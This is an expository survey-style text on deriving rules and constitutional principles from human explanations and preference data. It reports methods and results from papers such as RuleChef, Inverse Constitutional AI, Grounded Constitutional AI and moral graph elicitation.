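Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, kept a parser but used its rules to correct a classifier that was already trained. Annotators saw a sentence with a heat-map whose colours showed how much each word contributed to the classifier's answer. One classifier rated "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive and gave "distressing" little importance. The annotator labelled the sentence negative, described the pattern (a negative word, then "than", then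 a positive word) and asked for "distressing" to count for more.

The parser turns the description into the condition of a logic rule and the advice into its consequence. A matching program then looks for similar sentences, and it accepts words with similar embeddings, so it also finds "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining." Further training changes the classifier's weights to reduce

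$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha \sum_{p} (\phi_p - t_p)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ measures the errors on the labels that the rules supply. For each phrase $p$ that an annotator commented on, $\phi_p$ is its current importance, and the target $t_p$ is 1 if the annotator wanted it to count for more and 0 if less. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the advice counts. (The full formula has a similar term for pairs of phrases that affect each other.)

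In one test, three computer science students spent 80 minutes on 212 posts from one social network and wrote 34 explanations of what a hate-speech classifier was getting wrong. The classifier's F1 on posts from that network rose from 31.4 to 46.1. Spending the same time on plain labels gave 43.3 at best, and training on the fully labelled collection gave 52.5. The explanations also made this classifier's false alarms much more even across posts that mention different identity groups. For a classifier built on another language model, false alarms became less even, though they had become more even when the researchers applied only the advice about importance. The likely cause is the labels that the rules generated, about a quarter of which were wrong.

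An annotator can read and correct this kind of rule before training. After training, the rule's effect is spread through the model's weights, so deleting the rule from the list would not undo it.

### Language models that write the rules

A language model can now write the program itself, which removes most of the trouble with paraphrases. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, describe a system that uses a model only while the system is learning. They tested it on finding personal information to be removed from decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The model writes regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. One of them matches the court's case numbers, which consist of "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits.

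RuleChef runs the rules on labelled text, groups the failures by type and sends samples back to the model, which proposes patches. RuleChef keeps a patch only if precision improves or if F1 doesn't fall on held-out text, which the model doesn't see when writing patches. For dates, quantities and codes, the model's first rules scored an F1 of 74.2. Revising them with the held-out check raised F1 to 83.5. Without the check, F1 fell to 63.2, because the patches worked on little beyond the failures the model had seen.

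When two rules conflict, RuleChef applies the one with higher priority. If their priorities are equal, it compares their precision on the held-out text using the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate that allows for small samples. A rule that was right in two cases out of two has perfect precision, but two cases are little evidence, so its lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 34%. A rule that was right in 95 cases out of 100 has a lower bound of about 89%, so RuleChef would choose it over the first.

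People can also correct a rule in words. Kovács and colleagues noticed that the rule for quantities was picking up case numbers such as 1432/03, so they added a one-sentence note that such patterns are case numbers and should never match. A 92-second repair then raised F1 for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. F1 rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points for two other rules that received similar feedback, and fell by 2.7 for a category that received none. Repeated runs varied by about three points, so only the gain for quantities is clearly real. That gain is a single example, and the people who wrote the feedback had built the system.

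The quantity rule shows why a readable rule is useful even when there are tests. It matched only two passages in the held-out text, both correctly, so its measured precision was 100%. But someone reading the pattern could see what else it would match.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that also stores corrections as programs. The system answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer trials. Some questions ask for information the table doesn't contain. For instance, the table may record that a trial used the drug nivolumab, but not that nivolumab targets a protein called PD-1. The system first selects the relevant trials with a database query, then runs a short program that works out the missing value.

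When an expert corrects some values, a language model writes a program that reproduces the corrections. If there are at least six distinct values, the system withholds 30% of them from the model and accepts the program only if it agrees with at least 90% of the values shown to the model and at least 90% of those withheld. A program that only lists the answers shown to the model would fail this test.

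The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions by supplying the reference answers, so no clinician took part and nobody wrote an explanation. The system wrote 24 programs from these corrections, and its F1 on 1,201 other questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. In a separate run, the researchers drew corrections from only half of the trials, and the system wrote 25 programs. Accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. It had reached 91.9% on those same values with corrections from all the trials, so most of the improvement came from rules that carried over to new trials rather than from remembered answers.

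Results got much worse for one group of questions, about anti-VEGF agents, which are drugs that block a growth signal for blood vessels. Before the corrections, the system answered all 17 of these questions perfectly. Afterwards it applied a program learned for a neighbouring group of questions, and F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%, about what one correct answer in 17 would give. The program may have worked well for the questions it came from, but it was applied too broadly. The withheld values couldn't reveal this because they came from the same group as the rest. No one would have noticed the drop from the overall score either, which rose by seven points even though these 17 questions out of 1,201 lowered it by just over one.

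Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should have to approve each learned rule. The older practice of rechecking cornerstone cases would also have helped. The researchers used about a fifth of each group of questions for the corrections, so the system should have had correct answers to about four anti-VEGF questions. Rerunning those questions after each new program would probably have exposed the error.

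### Reasons that don't fit in a program

Once an explanation has become a program, it runs quickly. RuleChef's rules take 0.6 milliseconds per document, while asking a language model takes about 1.5 seconds. Software can run such rules while an assistant works. But rules work much less well for categories defined by meaning, such as names, places and organisations. For these, the model's first set of rules scored an F1 of only 7.4, and the best set after repeated revision scored 47.8. Asking the language model directly worked better. A rule that treated initials as people's names was right in 35% of its held-out matches, because ordinary abbreviations look the same.

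Rules can still handle the easy part of a task and leave the rest to a model. Kovács and colleagues also tried RuleChef on questions from bank customers, where 126 rules covered 62.5% of the questions with 97.6% precision. The language model covered all of them with 98% precision. If the rules abstain on the remaining questions, the bank pays for the model only on those.

Vague reasons are a separate problem that a better programmer can't solve. In the clinical trials experiment, one group of questions was about the role of an endpoint (a result that a trial is designed to measure) but didn't specify which of the table's endpoint fields was meant. The system got none of them right, before or after the corrections.

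The refund comment contains both kinds of reason. "Give the refund date first" converts easily into a labeling function, but "A grandstands" doesn't. A program could flag phrases like "we care deeply", but it would miss boasts worded differently and wrongly flag a manager's sincere apology. A labeling function could instead ask a language model whether a response grandstands, as long as the reviewer had first defined grandstanding.

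## How are shared themes and principles found in thousands of explanations?

A shop can't learn what its other reviewers want from one reviewer's complaint about grandstanding. If forty more complain of "waffle", "sales talk" or "sympathy before the answer", someone has to decide whether these are one complaint or several. Social scientists do this kind of work on interviews and survey answers, and they call it thematic analysis. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages of text and group the codes into themes.

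*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers summarise the text line by line, group the summaries into codes, and apply the codes back to the text to see where they fail. Each round produces broader codes than the last. They end up with a codebook that defines every code so that others can apply it.

Applying a codebook is harder than it sounds. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three people code 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI assistant. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several. Before working separately, the coders went through three rounds of calibration, in which they compared results, argued over borderline cases and wrote down a shared protocol. Liu and colleagues then measured the overlap between any two coders'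 sets of codes, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one coder gives a message "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another gives it "Grading" and "Research", they agree on one of the three codes used, so the similarity is 0.33. The calibrated coders averaged 0.52.

Simply counting agreements would have made them look far better. About two of the 72 codes apply to a typical message, so two coders agree on most of the other 70 without trying. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

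$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In one test in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), a model and the human coders agreed on 93% of ratings, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.20. Those two figures imply that chance would have produced about 91% agreement, because nearly everything received the same rating. Kappa can also understate agreement when one category dominates, and Gwet's AC1 for the same ratings was 0.97. An agreement figure therefore means little without knowing how common each category was.

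### How well models apply a codebook

Liu and colleagues gave five language models the same codebook and messages. The overlap between models and people averaged 0.30, well below the 0.52 between people, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

The researchers then asked an education specialist, who had taken no part in the coding, to compare pairs of code sets without knowing their source. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the specialist had a preference, the specialist chose the person's set 265 times and the model's 250 times. Results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with human coders, while the much older GPT-4o won 40%.

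People and models missed different things. When only one side had applied the code "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the specialist endorsed it 65% of the time if a model had applied it and 23% of the time if a person had. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adjusting support to pupils' levels, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people. Teachers who want tiered support often don't say so, which leaves the coder to infer it. Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not found by any model. The figures for single codes usually rest on fewer than 20 disputed cases, and all depend on one specialist's judgment, but they are enough to show that three people can agree because they all overlook the same thing. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) makes the same point about agreement scores in general.

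Teachers' requests don't explain a judgment. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) is closer, because researchers in that field code participants' comments to check the reasons behind their choices. The models failed at this coding. A shop could probably let a model count complaints about length, which people state outright. Comments such as "A grandstands" are more like tiered scaffolding, and a person should check how they are coded.

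### Finding themes without a codebook

A shop that has just collected its first thousand comments has no codebook. Older software for finding themes groups texts by their words or embeddings and lists the most typical words in each group. When Lam and colleagues ran one such program on hostile social media posts, it returned topics like "women, power, female". Such topics are accurate but don't show what the posts say about women in power.

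The LLooM system produces themes such as "Dismissal of women's concerns", each with a question for deciding whether a text belongs. It first has a model pick out quotations from each text and condense them into short bullet points. It pools the bullet points from all the texts and clusters their embeddings, so a text with two points can contribute to two themes. For each cluster, a model then proposes patterns that connect some of its members. A pattern doesn't have to fit the whole cluster, because clusters are messy and a label that covers everything in one tends to be vague. Finally, a model answers each theme's question for every text. LLooM can repeat the process on texts that matched no theme, or that matched only broad themes covering at least half the collection.

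Lam and colleagues tested LLooM on texts that people had already sorted by topic. LLooM recovered 74% of the human topics in summaries of bills from the US Congress, compared with 56% for GPT-4 Turbo working directly from the texts. On Wikipedia articles, LLooM recovered 81% and GPT-4 Turbo 82%, possibly because GPT-4 Turbo had seen the articles and their labels in training. In a third collection, which the researchers generated so that they knew its contents, LLooM's advantage was in narrow topics such as "health insurance", of which it found 71% and GPT-4 Turbo 55%. LLooM agreed with human annotators on which texts matched a theme about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (kappas of 0.63 and 0.645, against 0.64).

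These models are now old, and a current one might need less help, but the tendency toward broad themes remains. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model attached an average of 2.33 codes to each interview passage and a human coder attached 1.85, yet the human sorted the codes into a larger number of smaller themes. For a shop, the gift-card exception could disappear into a theme called "clarity".

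### Guessing principles from choices

A theme such as "directness" says what people care about but not what a model should do. For that, developers need principles. Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, starts from a written list of them, called a constitution, and has a model judge and revise responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) turned this around in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start from people's choices and look for a constitution that would reproduce them. Formally, they want the list $c$ that gives

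$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

where $p_o$ are the original choices, $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a model $M$ makes when it follows the list, and $n$ is the most principles allowed. The method needs no written explanations.

For each preference pair, a model proposes several principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software clusters the proposals and keeps one at random from each cluster. A model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it would drop the refund rule, which has 4% coverage. It ranks the remaining principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

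Findeis and colleagues tested the constitutions on human choices from AlpacaEval, a public collection for comparing chatbots. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. This is weak evidence about the constitution's value, because GPT-4o's choices already matched most people's preferences and may not have depended on it. They therefore reversed every choice, so that the "preferred" response was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. With about five times as many pairs, agreement was 34% without a constitution and 61% with one. The extracted principles can therefore carry useful information, at least for a capable model. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

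Reproducing choices is a weaker achievement than finding people's reasons. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different constitutions can fit the same data.

### Learning the differences between responses

Asking a model to explain each choice limits the results to explanations the model is likely to generate. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look at how the two responses differ, and only then at which one people chose. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's to get a list of numbers that represents the difference, but people can't interpret this list directly. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each list from 32 features. It can use only about four features per pair, which pushes each feature toward a single recognisable contrast.

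The features start out without names. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if its answers don't track the feature. They then estimate the feature's effect on people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bz + c\ell)}}$$

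Here $z$ is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the data. Without $\ell$, a feature could appear to matter merely because it occurs in longer responses.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven preference datasets, after removing maths, coding and other questions with a right answer, since embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a method scores a pair that A won higher than a pair that B won, which is 0.5 for guessing. The features averaged 0.672 and a reward model 0.766, so a few readable features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

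Some of the preferences they found were unwelcome. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. A developer with only the votes would have struggled to find which ones to change.

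Preferences also differed between collections. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a collection about helpful and harmless behaviour. Within one collection, annotators overall strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% tended to prefer paragraphs. A principle drawn from pooled data may therefore not describe any particular person's preferences.

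One of the collections included annotators' written explanations, which the method never used. Movva and colleagues had a model check 5,000 of them and found that 60.4% matched at least one of the features active in the same pair. But 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features, which suggests that many features are broad enough to fit almost any comment.

Written reasons from the annotators would have helped explain one result in the same collection. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read some of the pairs and concluded that the users' questions had nothing to do with sustainability. The annotators seem to have disliked the irrelevance. A developer who assumed they disliked the topic itself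 would have trained a model to avoid discussing the environment even when someone asked about it.

### Starting from written reasons

The "flurk in my glooben" example is similar, because the annotator's choice suggests a principle about detail but their comment was about tone. Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in Bell and colleagues' paper, gives the model that comment, so the resulting principle would be about openness.

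In the first step, GPT-4.1 mini reads the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's comment, then writes candidate principles. It is told to write one principle unless the comment clearly contains several, and to leave out anything specific to the conversation. Leaving out these details makes the principles reusable, but it also removes their scope. For example, "Give the refund date first" would lose its reference to refunds.

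Bell and colleagues add candidate principles from a second source, the PRISM survey, in which people described how AI should behave before talking to any of the models in the study. One person wrote that AI should be friendly and uplifting, show nothing vile or unethical, remember past conversations, and "Always be respectful." GPT-4.1 split this statement into three principles but did not list respect as one of them, perhaps because it treated respect as part of being friendly.

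The next step is to cluster the candidates. Findeis and colleagues used k-means, which requires the researcher to choose the number of groups in advance. Nobody knows beforehand how many distinct principles thousands of comments contain. If the number is too high, duplicates remain, and if it is too low, unrelated principles are grouped together. For the principles from comments, Bell and colleagues instead used hierarchical clustering, which typically starts with every candidate in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until the distance between those left exceeds a cut-off the researcher sets. An unusual principle can stay in a group of its own. In their data this gave 622 groups. The cut-off is still a judgment, which they made by trial and error, but a person can check it by reading a few pairs of principles near the limit.

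For the survey statements, they instead used proportionally fair clustering, which is designed to give any large enough set of similar statements a representative. They chose it because each survey statement stands for a person. They advise against it for annotators' comments because annotators can only comment on the prompts they receive, which may never touch on what worries them most.

A model then summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group of comments. Choosing one principle at random, as Findeis and colleagues did, can result in an oddly worded one. Summarising all of a large group produced long principles that just listed everything in it.

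In the scoring step, a model applies each summary to the original preference pairs, with the option of calling it irrelevant. If a principle is relevant to $r$ pairs and picks the human choice in $k$ of them, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{r + 9}$$

The 9 is a smoothing factor that lowers the scores of principles with little evidence. A principle that was right in both of its two relevant cases scores 2/11, or 18%. The refund rule, right in 30 cases out of 40, would drop from 75% to 61%. A general principle that was right in 585 cases out of 900 would drop only from 65% to 64%, placing it ahead of the refund rule. The formula helps keep out principles that were right by chance, but it also favours general advice over specific rules.

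Survey statements have no choices to predict, so Bell and colleagues rank those groups by how tightly their embeddings cluster, as a rough sign of consensus. This could rank ten people who use the same stock phrase above a hundred who express one concern in their own words. The researchers warn that neither score shows support for the principles, because the people behind the data never saw them. The final constitution takes the top five principles from each source.

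### Two lists in front of 51 people

Bell and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to make a second constitution from only the choices in the same HelpSteer2 data. They showed both constitutions to 51 people in the United States.

| Question | Preferred the grounded list | Preferred the list from choices | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
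| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a diverse public | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The 80% result for personal use is far from an even split. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they agreed about equally with principles from both lists, and Bell and colleagues found no significant difference on six of the seven qualities they asked about. The gap was widest on fairness, where the principles inferred from choices scored 4.33 out of 5 and the grounded ones scored 4.08.

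Part of the reason must be that hardly anyone objects to a sentence like "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user." Most ratings were above 4, which leaves little room for differences. The list from choices never mentions truth, and several of its ten principles are requests for detail or elaboration in slightly different words. People most often gave factual accuracy as the reason for their personal preference, in 19 of 51 answers, although the principle about accuracy ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles one at a time. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution amounts to more than its individual principles added together.

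The written reasons may not explain why participants preferred the grounded list. Half of that list came from PRISM, and participants' explanations suggest that this half influenced them. Across the two preference questions, 70 answers mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured the grounded list. Those subjects are much more common in PRISM than in annotators' comments. Words connected with fairness appear in 11.5% of PRISM statements and 0.7% of HelpSteer2 comments, and words connected with safety appear in 10.7% and 2.5%. The two methods also clustered and summarised their candidates differently. A fair test would run one method twice on the same preference pairs, with and without the comments, and leave PRISM out of both runs.

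A further experiment has the same weakness. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model trained on the grounded constitution and 37% from the other. The two models scored about the same on a general knowledge test. A constitution that includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" ought to produce a safer model than one that calls for engaging language, regardless of where the principle came from.

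### What annotators have no reason to mention

Bell and colleagues argue that annotators rarely mention fairness because they comment on the responses in front of them, which came from models already trained to behave well. If neither response insults the user, nobody writes "B is better because it doesn't insult anyone." Annotators therefore seldom mention principles that a model already follows, or dangers that arise only in unusual conversations. Because of this selection effect, which of people's values get recorded depends on the responses they happen to see.

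The keyword counts are only rough evidence for this, since they would miss a comment that called a response "snarky" but used none of the listed words for tone. HelpSteer2 and PRISM also asked different questions, and someone asked what principles AI should follow will think of fairness more readily than someone comparing two answers about gardening. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Movva and colleagues make the same point about choices, noting that if both responses in every pair share a trait, the data can't show whether people want it.

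The themes found in people's explanations depend partly on how the responses they saw were generated. PRISM collected conversations with 21 models, whose responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Another project gave its annotators the same instructions as PRISM but had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values. Those responses differed in substance, for instance in whether they offered practical steps or advice about attitude.

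For a shop, this means a theme's frequency in reviewers' comments is a poor guide to its importance. Frequent themes show where the current chatbot falls short. To learn what the chatbot should keep doing, the shop could include some deliberately bad responses in the comparisons or ask people directly.

### Asking people to check the result

The problem with asking people directly is that they answer in slogans. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives examples such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", from an earlier project in which the public voted on statements for a constitution. Two people could both vote for the second statement while wanting the AI to do opposite things.

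Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, is an interview. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, and let each pick one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. GPT-4 asked them what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about a choice they had made, or about a person they admired and what that person would pay attention to.

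GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list on a card about honesty, for example, might include ways the reader's words could be misunderstood, while another card might focus on doubts about the evidence. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied with it, and Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% arrived at a card. The other methods lack this editing step. HelpSteer2's annotators never saw the principles that Bell and colleagues extracted from their comments, so they couldn't correct misreadings.

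The second half of the process links the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If most thought so, Klingefjord and colleagues added an arrow to the graph from the first value to the second. After merging duplicates, they had 85 values and 100 arrows.

PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for web pages, ranked the values. If people judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, then C also gains from the vote for A. On the abortion question, women with experience of that decision expressed "Informed Autonomy" most often. This value rose toward the top as more people took part, even though the system was not told which participants had relevant experience. In a simple count of votes, its position slipped slightly.

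Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. Of those asked, 89.1% felt that it represented them well, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph, even though others had often judged a different value wiser. People whose first messages were more ideological felt just as well represented as the rest.

This kind of approval is weaker evidence than it looks. In Wu's choice blindness study, most annotators went along with a choice they had never made, and a fluent card from GPT-4 is easier to accept than that. Participants had also just spent several minutes talking with the model that wrote the card, so they may have adopted its phrasing. A simple check would be to alter one line of some cards and count how many people object.

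The stories raise a more serious doubt because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Some arrows may therefore reflect GPT-4's ranking of the two values, which the story persuaded most readers to accept. Showing half the participants a reversed story, in which the person moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other, would reveal how many arrows depend on how the story is told.

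Klingefjord and colleagues mixed cards from the three questions and asked participants which were wise to apply to the question they had picked. Participants chose cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the others 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards may have been less specific than they looked, since it's odd that a card written for a parent with a stubborn son should suit a question about rioters' weapons as well as a card written for that question.

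## Does a list of extracted principles settle a new case?

Suppose the shop now has a list of principles that its reviewers have read and approved. A customer asks something new, the chatbot drafts two responses, and the shop wants to use the list to choose between them. Clifford and colleagues argue that a list alone isn't enough, because it doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict.

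Extracting principles and using them to choose between two responses can be divided into three jobs. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator applies each principle to a pair of responses and votes for A, for B or for "not applicable". An executor combines the principles into one choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from people's choices, the executor is usually a language model with the whole list in its prompt.

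Coverage (how often a principle applies) and accuracy (how often it is right when it does) describe a single principle. Reconstruction accuracy describes an executor $E$, and agreement compares it with another executor $E'$. If $y_i$ is the person's choice on pair $i$, $\hat{y}_i^{E}$ is the executor's choice and $n$ is the number of pairs, then

$$\text{RA}(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i^{E} = y_i] \qquad \text{Agr}(E,E') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i^{E} = \hat{y}_i^{E'}]$$

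Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Two executors that each match people on 60 pairs out of 100 might agree with each other on all 100 or on as few as 20. Measuring agreement doesn't require human choices, so the shop could do it on questions that no reviewer has seen.

### One list, several answers

In an invented case, the shop has three principles and has measured their accuracy on past choices:

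- State any exception that affects the customer (80%).
- Answer the question before saying anything else (70%).
- Prefer the shorter response (60%).

A customer who paid partly with a gift card asks when a refund will arrive. Response A gives the date in one sentence. Response B apologises for the wait, gives the date and adds that the gift-card part will take ten days longer. The principle about exceptions favours B, and the other two favour A.

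A majority vote picks A, two to one. A priority order uses the most accurate principle that applies, so it picks B. A vote weighted by accuracy, like the one BabbleLabble uses for labeling functions, also picks B, but with only a 53% chance that B is the better response.

A model judge also has to pick A or B, so its choice here will match one of these methods, though perhaps for a different reason. In other cases, its choice can match none of them. If the customer had paid entirely by bank card, the principle about exceptions wouldn't apply and every counting method would pick A. The model might still pick B because of the apology, which no principle on the list mentions.

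Prompts for model judges tend not to specify how to weigh the principles. Clifford and colleagues ask the model which response is better "overall" under the principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) uses a newer prompt that forbids the model to invent extra criteria and tells it to avoid responses that violate an "important principle". The model still has to decide which principles are important.

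*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measured how often principles conflict by having GPT-4o apply 21 of them to human preference pairs from two safety datasets. At least two principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. When at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, annotators had still chosen the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. GPT-4o may have misread some of these pairs, but principles can evidently agree and still fail to predict what people choose.

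### The experiment

Clifford and colleagues used human choices from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). They ran the whole process with six models on each collection, which gave 18 configurations. In each configuration, they selected the set of 30 principles whose majority vote gave the best results on the training pairs, then tested several executors on new pairs.

Given the same principles, the model judge and majority vote made the same choice 73.4% of the time. The judge matched people's choices on 64.5% of the new pairs, and majority vote on 60.7%. These three averages imply that both were right on about 49% of the pairs and both wrong on about 24%. When they differed, the judge was right about 57% of the time, so its way of combining principles was only slightly better than counting them.

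Majority vote did poorly partly because of the principles themselves. It scored 69.5% on the training pairs and almost nine points lower on new ones, while the judge's score fell by two points. In one configuration, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and was right every time. On the 128 test pairs, at least half of the principles never applied, and those that did were right about 60% of the time on average.

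Clifford and colleagues suspect that the judge does better because it can ignore a bad principle or fill a gap with its own preferences. If so, some of the 64.5% doesn't come from the list. They didn't measure how much by testing a judge without any principles. Findeis and colleagues did test one, and on AlpacaEval the list made little difference unless they reversed people's choices.

Different lists can also fit the same choices, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledged. On PRISM, lists proposed by DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini led to almost equal accuracy on new pairs (65.7% and 66.0%). The DeepSeek list included understanding the user's concern and staying true to a character's traits. The GPT-4o mini list included giving practical advice about cash flow and more detailed cleaning steps. At most one of these lists can be a good explanation of people's choices, and quite possibly neither is.

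### The same words, read by different models

The executors disagreed although they worked from the same list. Models can also disagree about what a single principle implies. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 principles. Any two models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it did, they favoured the same response 72% of the time. A single model asked again repeated its vote 81% of the time, even with its temperature set to zero. Switching models therefore added about eight points to the disagreement found when the same model was asked twice.

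The weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, accounts for a good part of this. Without it, average agreement between models rises to 75%. The pair that agreed most, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, reached 80%, about the same as one model's agreement with itself. Findeis and colleagues likewise found that a list made with GPT-4o worked well with Claude models, with some loss, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5. Principles may therefore transfer more reliably between stronger models, though none of these models is among today's best.

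Principles written by people cause the same difficulty. OpenAI's model spec is a long published document that sets out how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against the spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, and OpenAI's o3 in 36%. Pairs of models agreed 68% to 77% of the time. The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than carelessness.

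In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in over 85% of conversations about a rule on recognising a right to equality and fair treatment.

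He and colleagues then gave the models conventions like those judges follow when reading statutes. They told the models to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose, or to follow one of ten more specific conventions. For the five most disputed rules, the models usually agreed with each other more when given such an instruction. But an instruction to read a rule narrowly makes the models consistent even if whoever wrote the rule meant it broadly.

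A shop could look for badly worded principles before it uses them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure a rule's ambiguity by asking many people whether it permits a particular case. If the average answer is $\bar{x}$, where 1 means that it does and 0 that it doesn't, then disagreement on that case is

$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

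$d$ is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly split. If 15 out of 20 people think the rule permits the case, $d$ is 0.75. The rule's score is the average over many cases. One of Dong and colleagues' examples is a ban on students using AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. They mostly used simulated people, whose scores correlated with those from real people in the one subject where they compared the two. When they asked a model directly how ambiguous a rule was, it failed on rules that sounded decisive but weren't, and "Don't grandstand" could well be such a rule.

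### Rewriting principles that fail

Clifford and colleagues tried to repair the principles with a procedure they call ICAI+. It has a model propose candidate principles from people's choices, then tests each one on up to 100 training pairs. In most configurations, ICAI+ discards a candidate if its coverage is below 2% after 50 pairs, or if its accuracy is below 55% after more than four votes. If accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the model rewrites the principle after seeing some of its successes and failures, and the new version goes back into the pool for testing. This continues until there are 50 principles.

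The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. The unrefined method produced advice such as using bullet points for clarity, whereas a typical ICAI+ principle is to give concrete details about a product's features unless the user wants a short or simple answer. The refund rule could pass the coverage test at 4%, but it would come up only about four times in 100 pairs, so ICAI+ would accept it on very little evidence that it was right.

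These are the average shares of new pairs on which each executor matched people's choices:

| Executor | Unrefined principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

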